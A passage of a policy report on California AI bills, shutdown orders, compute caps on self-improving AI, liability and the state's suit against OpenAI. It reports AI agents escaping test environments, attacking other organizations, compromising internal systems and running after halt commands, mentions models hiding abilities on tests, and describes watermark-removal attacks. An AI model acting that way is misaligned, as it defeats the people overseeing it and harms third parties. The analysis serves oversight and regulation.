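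The critics' most practical complaint was vagueness. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on an industry risk-management blog, argued that "emergency" is a matter of judgment, and that unless someone defines it in advance, whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure what counts as one. Opponents of state regulation can also argue that a governor who could switch off a company's main product would have a much stronger weapon than the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic, and might use it against a company that had criticized him.

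### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

AB 1 would turn many of these recommendations into law. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 with Attorney General Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz, and his support should help the bill pass the Assembly.

The bill would rewrite SB 53 rather than add a separate law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary on her website, describes these main changes:

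- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally, as well as before release.
- The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers.
- Reportable incidents would include the recent cases in which developers lost control of their agents. Developers would have 24 hours to report one, or one hour if it put lives at imminent risk.
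- Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one.
- More whistleblowers would have protection, or stronger protection than they have now.

A "large frontier developer" would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would replace SB 53's revenue test, so the strictest duties would also apply to a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

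Having the state assign evaluators addresses the main problem with SB 813, which lets a developer choose its own verifier. The Gujarat pollution experiment gives good reason to expect evaluators to report more honestly when the company doesn't choose them. An evaluator inside the company can also see a problem as it develops, months before an annual auditor would. But evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may start to think like them. Bank regulators, who also place examiners inside large banks, have long worried about this and rotate their staff. California could do the same if it can find enough qualified people.

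Faster reporting would make a real difference if companies detect incidents, since SB 53 allows them 15 days.

Emergency orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. AB 1 would not require companies to get the state's permission before each release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act, a federal bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require permission before each release through a licensing system. Licensing makes developers justify a model before it puts anyone at risk, but the regulator must then judge every model, including the safe ones, and a slow regulator delays them all. Emergency powers leave most releases alone but depend on officials recognizing danger in time.

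According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Developers would then have to assess and address it even without a demonstrated path to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, though he expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems.

### SB 27 and the proposed moratorium

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more aggressive. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day and with the same sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

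Each company would publish a monthly report on how it divides its computing resources among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker's office was still working out what that would cost. Cal OES could then do several things that no American state has done before:

- limit the computing resources a company devotes to frontier research and development
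- require it to spend a minimum share on reducing risk
- delay or limit its internal use of new models that automate AI research

Focal News reported that Cal OES would review the cap on research and the delay every quarter. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, and perhaps absolute limits on them. He endorses the bill because he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He says he would have rejected a similar bill a year earlier for fear that officials would carry it out badly.

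Reactions among AI company employees were mixed but more favorable than one might expect. Mowshowitz lists an OpenAI researcher who supports both bills and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes his company will back them. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's reliance on shares of computing power. None spoke for their employers, and people who post about a safety bill may not represent their colleagues.

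| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strictest duties apply to** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on it and have trained a model above 10^25 operations |
| **Central duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Assess and address catastrophic risk before internal use and release | Report computing use and stay within state limits |
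| **Outside check** | Auditor the developer hires | Evaluators the state assigns | Independent verification of monthly reports |
| **Who could halt work** | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Cal OES, by emergency order | Cal OES, by limiting research or delaying internal use |

A third proposal, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU described a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of a package that would also ensure emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium must define what it forbids, though it needs no quarterly calculations. A mistake in that definition would do more harm than one in a bill that lets officials adjust the limits.

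### What a shutdown order would stop

An AI model is a file of numbers, and a company shuts it down by stopping the computers that run it. The file remains, so a shutdown order can be reversed. That is a strong argument for being willing to issue one, but it also means the state has to keep checking that nobody has restarted the model.

California can order a company in the state to shut down a model running elsewhere. A company in San Francisco can stop a job in a Texas data center with a command, and the state can ask a court to punish the company if it disobeys. The state's power is much weaker over a developer with no presence in California. An order that withdraws a model from customers in every state would also be open to a Commerce Clause challenge, so a first order limited to California users, or to activity the company runs from California, would be easier to defend. But that narrower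 order might be useless if the danger comes from an agent on the internet.

Copies of a model that run outside the developer's own data centers are harder to shut down. Developers sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run them in their own data centers. An order should therefore require a developer to list every place where its model runs and to bind its partners by contract to stop it. An order to a developer cannot stop copies made from stolen weights, or from open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on gaps in the country's AI law, covers "irreversible release" and the "power to stop" under separate headings. California would be wise to separate them too, because it can act effectively on open weights only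 before they are published.

The technology for shutting down models that a company controls is fairly encouraging. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the agents in the July attack had spread their 70,000 messages and files evenly over four days, they would have sent one about every five seconds, so a halt order would have stopped them after about seven more messages or files.

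But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and in July the slow part was noticing that anything was wrong. Stopping a model's output also doesn't remove a program it has already planted on another company's server. The halt system also has to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure during the cybersecurity tests, and a halt command that travels over the same network could fail when the company most needs it.

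Regular drills would test all this. An embedded evaluator could order a halt without warning, time how long each copy takes to stop, and check for processes that keep running. The company should run some drills on fully deployed models, because a switch that works on one small test job may fail on a service spread over a dozen data centers.

### Evidence, review and the services that depend on a model

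The longer a suspension lasts, the more evidence the state should need before ordering it. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from one model, or about $5.7 million an hour. The model may be about to cause $1 billion in damage, which a suspension would certainly prevent. Counting only lost revenue, a one-hour suspension is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.6%. A three-day suspension costs $411 million, so the chance must be above 41%. A 30-day suspension costs over $4 billion, so only a larger disaster could justify it.

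Real cases also involve deaths and harm to customers that a dollar figure doesn't measure. But the example suggests that a sensible design would let Cal OES act on thin evidence for a few hours and require much better evidence for each extension. A single standard of evidence would either prevent officials from acting early or let them close a company's main business on a suspicion.

The law should also name events that justify the first few hours of a shutdown. These could include a model entering another organization's computers without permission, defeating the controls meant to contain it, or continuing to run after a halt command. Officials can establish these facts faster than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain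 an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately. That describes the problem well, but officials could argue for days about what "adequately" means.

People other than state officials should also be able to start an emergency pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national AI program, would let both technical staff and leaders trigger one. Engineers often see trouble first, so a law could protect those who in good faith halt a computing job they believe is dangerous, even if they turn out to be wrong.

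Review of a shutdown order has to be quick, because a company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars before an ordinary court hearing. California already has a precedent in Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. Its inspectors can bar workers from an area with an imminent hazard, and an employer that objects can get a hearing within 24 hours. An AI shutdown order could work the same way, with a judge and a technical adviser cleared to see confidential evidence. Quick review by someone outside the governor's control is also the best protection against a governor who wants to punish a critic.

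By then a shutdown may have affected many people. Hospitals, banks and other software companies build their services on frontier models, and a model that disappears without warning could itself cause accidents. Bureau of AI advises companies to write down what would fail if a model stopped and then run a drill. Cal OES needs the same information from developers, at least for hospitals, utilities and emergency services. It could then choose the narrowest order that would work:

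1. Stop a training run or an internal test, which affects no customers.
2. Cut agents off from the internet and other tools while ordinary chat continues.
3. Move customers back to an older model.
4. Suspend the model entirely.

The July attack would have required only the first. The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. That showed a government can get leading models taken off the market, but the procedure was a poor example to follow because it relied on export controls, which exist for another purpose.

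### Defining and checking a cap on self-improvement

A cap on recursive self-improvement needs a definition that a company can't easily avoid. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A company could avoid a rule with that wording by having one engineer approve each step. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would be too broad, because engineers throughout the industry already use AI to write ordinary code.

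SB 27 mostly avoids the problem by limiting things that evaluators can count. Each measure has weaknesses.

**A cap on the share of computing used for research** may not limit research for long, because a company can increase its total computing. If a company uses 60 units for research, 30 for customers and 10 for reducing risk, a 50% cap would force it to cut research to 50 units. But if its total then doubled to 200 units, it could use 100 for research, two-thirds more than before the cap. It could also raise its total by giving customers free use. Companies also learn to do more with each unit, so even a fixed limit of 50 units would slow research less every year. Quarterly adjustments would help, but officials would have to predict these changes rather than react to them.

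**A minimum share for reducing risk** raises the problem of deciding which work counts. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, and most companies would classify that work as safety. Cal OES could publish a list of qualifying projects, such as research on detecting deception, and update it as the field changes.

**A delay before internal use** is easier to check, and it would slow ordinary research less than the runaway process that legislators fear. Suppose a company needs three months to develop each new model with the help of the last one, which gives it four generations a year. A one-month wait would reduce that to three. If automation cut development time to one month, the same wait would reduce twelve generations a year to six. The main weakness is the definition of a new model, because a developer could give its own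 researchers a slightly better version every week and call each one an update. The law could address this by restarting the clock whenever a version's scores on chosen tests rise by more than a set amount.

**Limiting how fast AI capabilities advance** comes closest to the goal. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) described the idea behind SB 27 as "speed limits". This approach is also the easiest to game, since a company could train a model to hide its ability on the tests that set the limit. Tests that measure one generation of models well may also be too easy for the next.

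Evaluators should be able to verify the totals, because frontier training needs huge numbers of chips and they can compare a company's figures with its chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices. Checking what each job was for takes more work. If a company mislabels 5% of its jobs and an evaluator examines 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one mislabeled job is about 99%. If it mislabels only 1%, the chance falls to 63%. Evaluators should examine the largest jobs more often, because one mislabeled training run may use more computing than thousands of small experiments. They also need to understand the code well enough to recognize a false label, and people with that skill are scarce.

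Even a cap that worked perfectly would also hold back useful work, because companies use the same research computing to make models more accurate, cheaper and better at finding security flaws. A state cap would slow California's developers but not foreign ones. If legislators want to test the idea before accepting these drawbacks, they could require SB 27's monthly reports first and let Cal OES impose limits only after it has several months of verified figures. An ordinary statute signed in 2027 would not start those reports until 2028, so the legislature would have to pass an urgency statute to get them sooner.

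## Enforcing the rules and assigning liability

A shutdown order or a duty to report works only if a company expects to lose more by ignoring it than by obeying it. California can impose that loss in several ways, which differ in who can bring a case and who receives the money.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it mainly deters | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil penalty** | Usually the attorney general | Breaking a rule, even if no harm follows | The government |
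| **Court order** | The attorney general and, under some laws, private plaintiffs | Continuing or repeating the conduct | Usually nobody |
| **Lawsuit for damages** | People and businesses that suffered harm | Carelessness that causes provable harm | Whoever sued |
| **Consumer-protection suit** | Public prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Deceptive or unfair business conduct | The government gets penalties, and customers get refunds |
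| **Condition on a corporate approval** | The official who approved the deal | Breaking the promises that won approval | Usually nobody |

### What SB 53's penalty is worth

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can face this penalty for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. This keeps enforcement consistent and spares developers private lawsuits over paperwork, but it makes enforcement depend on one office's budget and priorities.

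The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

A company that cares only about money will also consider the chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = chance that the state detects and proves the violations × number of violations × penalty for each

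The table applies the $1 million maximum. The chances and the numbers of violations are illustrative, because nobody has data on either.

| Chance of detection and proof | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million | $90 million |

Suppose a developer could gain $5 million by skipping a safety test that its framework requires. If a court would count the skipped test as one violation, the penalty would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the court would count 10 violations, the penalty would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 50%. With 100 violations, the chance would need to be above only 5%.

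The number of violations matters as much as the size of the penalty for each one, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a developer sells a model for 100 days without a safeguard it promised, a court might find one violation or 100. The legislature could settle this by making each day without the safeguard a separate violation.

The state can also raise the chance of detecting violations. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine, but it keeps each fine smaller, which is fairer to a company that made an honest mistake.

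Economists usually advise setting a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation causes $20 million of expected harm and the state catches one in four such violations, the penalty should be $80 million. SB 53's cap is far below that. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, in cases involving actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on developers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue.

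The best argument for California's low cap on fines is that most of the law's duties concern documents, and nobody yet knows how courts will interpret vague safety commitments. A large fine for breaking a commitment would also give companies another reason to promise less. Violations also bring bad publicity and evidence that injured people can use in their own lawsuits. These consequences may deter a well-known company more than a $1 million fine does, but they matter less to a little-known one.

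### California's suit against OpenAI

The state's first major enforcement case over the July attack on Hugging Face relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The office rejects the idea that "rogue" AI explains the attack.

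The state makes these main allegations:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, while assuring the public that it kept the experiments under strict control.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
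- It broke its own internal policies.
- Its agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. They also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger number is hard to interpret because it could include many trivial cases. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

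The lawsuit may help with that problem because the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question its employees under oath. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

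Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own agents. But similar problems at competitors don't show that OpenAI took enough care. If OpenAI knew about those problems before July, they may even help the state argue that the danger was foreseeable.

### What the older laws can do

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't identify anyone who was deceived. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as public health and safety.

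Neither law has a damage threshold like SB 53's, so Cal OES's view that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack doesn't prevent a claim under either one. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the act's duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The state could probably also use a violation of SB 53 as the basis for an "unlawful" practice claim.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The size of the penalty again depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a hypothetical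 one million customers as a violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $5 billion.

California courts have accepted very large numbers of violations when calculating penalties. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed a $1,250 penalty for each of roughly 240,000 violations, including individual brochures and other marketing materials. The state's claims about OpenAI's statements could therefore bring far larger penalties than its claims about the attack.

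Making a company surrender its profits could matter more than either penalty because it removes the incentive to break the law. But the agents were taking a test and earned OpenAI no money directly, so the state would have to show how much the company gained from testing cheaply or reassuring its customers.

Public nuisance may be the hardest claim to predict. In 2019, after a 19-year case, California cities and counties used it to win a $305 million settlement from companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had extended the doctrine too far. OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem that caused the July attack, but California can answer that the later incidents show a continuing danger.

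Older laws can cover new kinds of accidents that the legislature didn't foresee. In January 2025, Bonta warned businesses that existing laws already applied to AI, according to *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'* (Clough, 2025). Older laws may also survive federal preemption more easily. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would not have preempted them.

The disadvantage of older laws is that companies may not learn what "unfair" means until a judge decides a case years later. Developers therefore have little guidance about how to isolate a test or how closely to monitor it, and any order will bind only OpenAI. An AI-specific law can give every developer that guidance at once. It can also make an older law easier to enforce, since prosecutors can cite a company's published safety framework as evidence.

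Private groups are trying to take more of the industry to court. In November 2026, four nonprofits filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

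Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time or other resources to fight the practice it is challenging, which may help the nonprofits. But private plaintiffs under this law can win only injunctions and restitution, so the case can't compensate anyone for an injury. A few AI laws let people sue for more. The companion chatbot law allows users to seek damages, and SB 53 itself lets protected whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

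Florida has combined more legal theories in one case. Its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes product liability, negligence and deceptive-practices claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Personal liability can deter an executive even when the fine is too small to matter to the company, though it may also make executives too cautious or harder to recruit.

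### Choosing a standard of liability

SB 53 does not set a liability standard for harm, so California's courts will mostly apply general rules to decide who pays when AI injures someone.

Under a **negligence** rule, a developer pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. This rewards precaution, because a careful company owes nothing. But the injured person has to prove what a careful company would have done, and most of the evidence is inside the developer's own systems. California courts also usually don't let businesses recover purely financial losses from a negligent party they had no prior relationship with. In 2019 the state's supreme court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Shops that closed because an AI agent had disabled a payment network might also be unable to recover their losses.

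Under **strict liability**, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. California already applies it to makers of defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, or whether testing a very capable model is abnormally dangerous.

Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to different decisions. Suppose an experiment is worth $3 million to a developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm to others, so the expected harm is $5 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions expects to pay nothing and goes ahead, as long as running the experiment at all does not count as careless. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million and cancels the experiment.

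That is the right decision in this example, but strict liability can also stop useful work. If the same experiment would give the public $10 million in medical knowledge that the developer can't sell, society would be better off with the experiment going ahead. Strict liability would be especially severe for open-weight developers, because they might have to pay for harm caused by strangers who modified their models.

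**A safe harbor** limits either kind of liability. Ohio's, in place since 2018, gives companies a defense against certain data-breach claims if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. A safe harbor gives companies certainty and a reason to meet voluntary standards, but it also gives them less reason to exceed those standards. The legal presumption that the legislature removed from SB 813 would have been a milder version of a safe harbor. SB 53 offers no safe harbor, so a developer can comply with every reporting duty and still lose a negligence case.

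California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in lawsuits over harm from that system that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) explains that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and that it is unclear how courts will apply the law.

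Under AB 316, a defendant can't escape liability merely by showing that its AI acted on its own, but the injured person still has to prove negligence or another basis for liability. In a lawsuit over the July attack, OpenAI couldn't use that defense, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that hundreds of its agents would cooperate. That argument will get weaker for every developer as more incidents become public.

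The law also covers companies that use AI. If a small business buys an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, the business can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that the developer was partly or wholly at fault. This seems sensible, since people chose to build the agent and give it access.

### Whether liability can replace safety rules

Some opponents of detailed regulation would rely mainly on liability, for good reasons. A legislature has to choose precautions in advance, while a jury can consider what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Liability has no compute threshold, so it can also apply to small but dangerous models. Developers remain free to find cheaper safeguards, and insurers may require good safeguards before they sell a policy.

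But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $500 million, or 1% of its assets. A $2 billion safeguard that removes the danger would therefore be worth the money to the public but not to the developer. Economists call this gap in incentives the judgment-proof problem.

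Insurance may not be enough to compensate victims. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims might also die before they could sue.

The problem depends on the company's assets as well as the size of the disaster. A developer with $50 billion could pay in full for a $1 billion accident, but a frontier developer with $100 million could pay only a tenth. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its civil penalties, including some of those that liability deters least. If legislators keep that exemption, they could still require smaller frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance.

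Another proposal, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is to charge companies for near misses. If an accident caused $1 million in damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual damages, and this award would be 100 times those damages. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen.

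A civil penalty for dangerous near misses would not be tied to a victim's losses, although a court could still strike down a grossly excessive one. For disasters that could bankrupt a developer, the state also needs preventive rules, such as containment requirements and outside checks. Liability works better for the many smaller harms that a company can pay for and a legislature can't list in advance.

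### Terms attached to OpenAI's restructuring

The attorney general can also obtain safety commitments when a company needs his cooperation. He supervises charities to ensure they use their assets for their stated purpose, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business in 2025, it needed Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the plan in court.

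Bonta agreed that October, after OpenAI signed a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order the business to halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The company also promised to stay in California.

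OpenAI's agreement goes further than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53 lets a company choose its own internal governance and gives no state official the power to stop a release. The agreement gives that power to people inside the company who can see confidential test results, and the attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

The July attack showed that a power to halt releases doesn't help much when the danger comes from an internal test. The committee could have examined how the company ran such tests, but its members depend on what the staff tell them. Critics had already asked Bonta to reopen the deal for other reasons. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman showed that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI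 Coalition* (2026).

This kind of leverage is also uneven, because Google, Meta and Anthropic had no charity to reorganize and Bonta could not demand the same terms from them. He negotiated OpenAI's terms without a public vote, and an official with less interest in safety could have asked for less, or traded safety for jobs in the state. Once a deal has closed, the attorney general can enforce its terms but has much less power to get new ones. If legislators think a safety committee should be able to stop a dangerous release, they can pass a law requiring every large frontier developer to have such a committee.

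## Regulating particular uses of generative AI

SB 53 does not help a warehouse worker whom faulty software has marked for dismissal, because that software almost certainly uses a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. California addresses such harms through use-based rules, which apply to a product or activity regardless of the model involved.

Legislators who write a use-based rule can usually point to people the use has already hurt. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill on labeling AI content, describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was a deepfake. An agency that knows the field often already exists, such as California's Labor Commissioner, who investigates wage theft and retaliation. These rules also don't affect most research,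 since a laboratory that never offers its model to the public has no product to label or audit.

The same feature leaves dangers that arise before release uncovered, such as the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators also tend to write use-based laws one harm at a time, which creates gaps between some and overlaps between others.

Overlapping laws can be hard on small companies. Suppose a five-person start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model to make a chatbot that befriends teenagers and draws pictures for them. Although SB 53 requires nothing of it, the start-up probably has to publish a summary of its training data, put hidden labels in the pictures, and maintain a protocol for users who talk about suicide. From July 2027, it must also assess the chatbot's risks to children.

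Some of these rules will work much better than others. To work, a rule needs definitions clear enough for a company to tell whether it is covered, a way for outsiders to test whether the company complied, and an agency with the staff and legal power to enforce it.

| Law | Main duty | Start date | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Transparency Act** (SB 942, AB 853, SB 1000, AB 2713) | Developers label AI-made images, video and audio; platforms show the labels | Developers: 2 August 2026, with new wording from 30 September; platforms and model-hosting sites: 1 January 2027; camera makers: 1 January 2028 | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |
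| **AB 2013** | Summarize training data | 1 January 2026 | The statute names nobody |
| **SB 243** | Safety protocols for companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, through lawsuits |
| **SB 1119** | Protect children who use companion chatbots | Main duties: 1 July 2027; first audits: by 1 January 2029 | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| **SB 947** | Have a human check automated discipline and firing | 1 July 2027 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
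| **SB 951** | Disclose when AI causes a mass layoff | 1 January 2027 | Same as for other layoff notices |

### Labels for AI-made images, video and audio

The AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as SB 942. AB 853 postponed its start by seven months and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote the developers' duties. As an urgency statute, it took effect the day Newsom signed it.

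Under the act's current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio the system creates or alters. The label must identify the producer, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The producer must also offer a free tool for checking files or direct users to someone else's. The act does not require labels for text, or for cropping, resizing and six other minor edits.

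One of the two main ways companies hide labels is to attach signed metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. Under the leading standard, C2PA, the company's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether somebody has changed it since. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata.

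A watermark, by contrast, is part of the picture itself. In a simplified version, the software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, so that a detector can read 64 hidden bits (ones and zeros). An ordinary photograph would match about half of them by chance. If the detector reports a watermark whenever at least 50 bits match, it can still detect one after editing has damaged up to 14 bits. It would also falsely flag about one in 280,000 ordinary photographs, or about 350 a day on a platform that receives 100 million of them daily. Requiring 56 matching bits would reduce false alarms to about one in 3.6 billion, but the detector would then miss any watermark with more than 8 damaged bits.

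Large companies increasingly use both methods. OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, Google's watermark, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Google DeepMind's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), reports that SynthID outperformed earlier watermarks in image quality, detection and resistance to a wide range of changes.

Good watermarks survive ordinary editing much better than deliberate attacks. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues tested RivaGAN, a particularly durable watermark. Existing removal methods, such as blurring the picture or adding noise, removed it from no more than 3% of images. Adding noise and then having a generative model rebuild each picture removed it from 93% to 99%. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, an attack that works without any knowledge of the watermark. After the attack, the most resistant watermark they tested was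 detectable in only 43% of images.

Metadata often disappears even when no one tries to remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labeled only about 30% of its 516 test posts.

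The duties that begin in January 2027 address this problem. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies them to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms may not knowingly strip a label if they can technically avoid it. Under the 2026 amendments in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), they must also detect labels that follow widely adopted standards, show users what the labels reveal, and let them inspect the details. An outsider can test whether platforms meet these duties by uploading a labeled file and checking the result, as the Post did.

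Detecting a missing label doesn't show who removed it, and a label can also be false. The Assembly committee pointed out that someone can feed a genuine photograph into an AI system and get back the same picture with an AI watermark. A politician could use this trick to discredit a real photograph of a bribe. Even an accurate label shows only how a file was made, not whether its caption is true.

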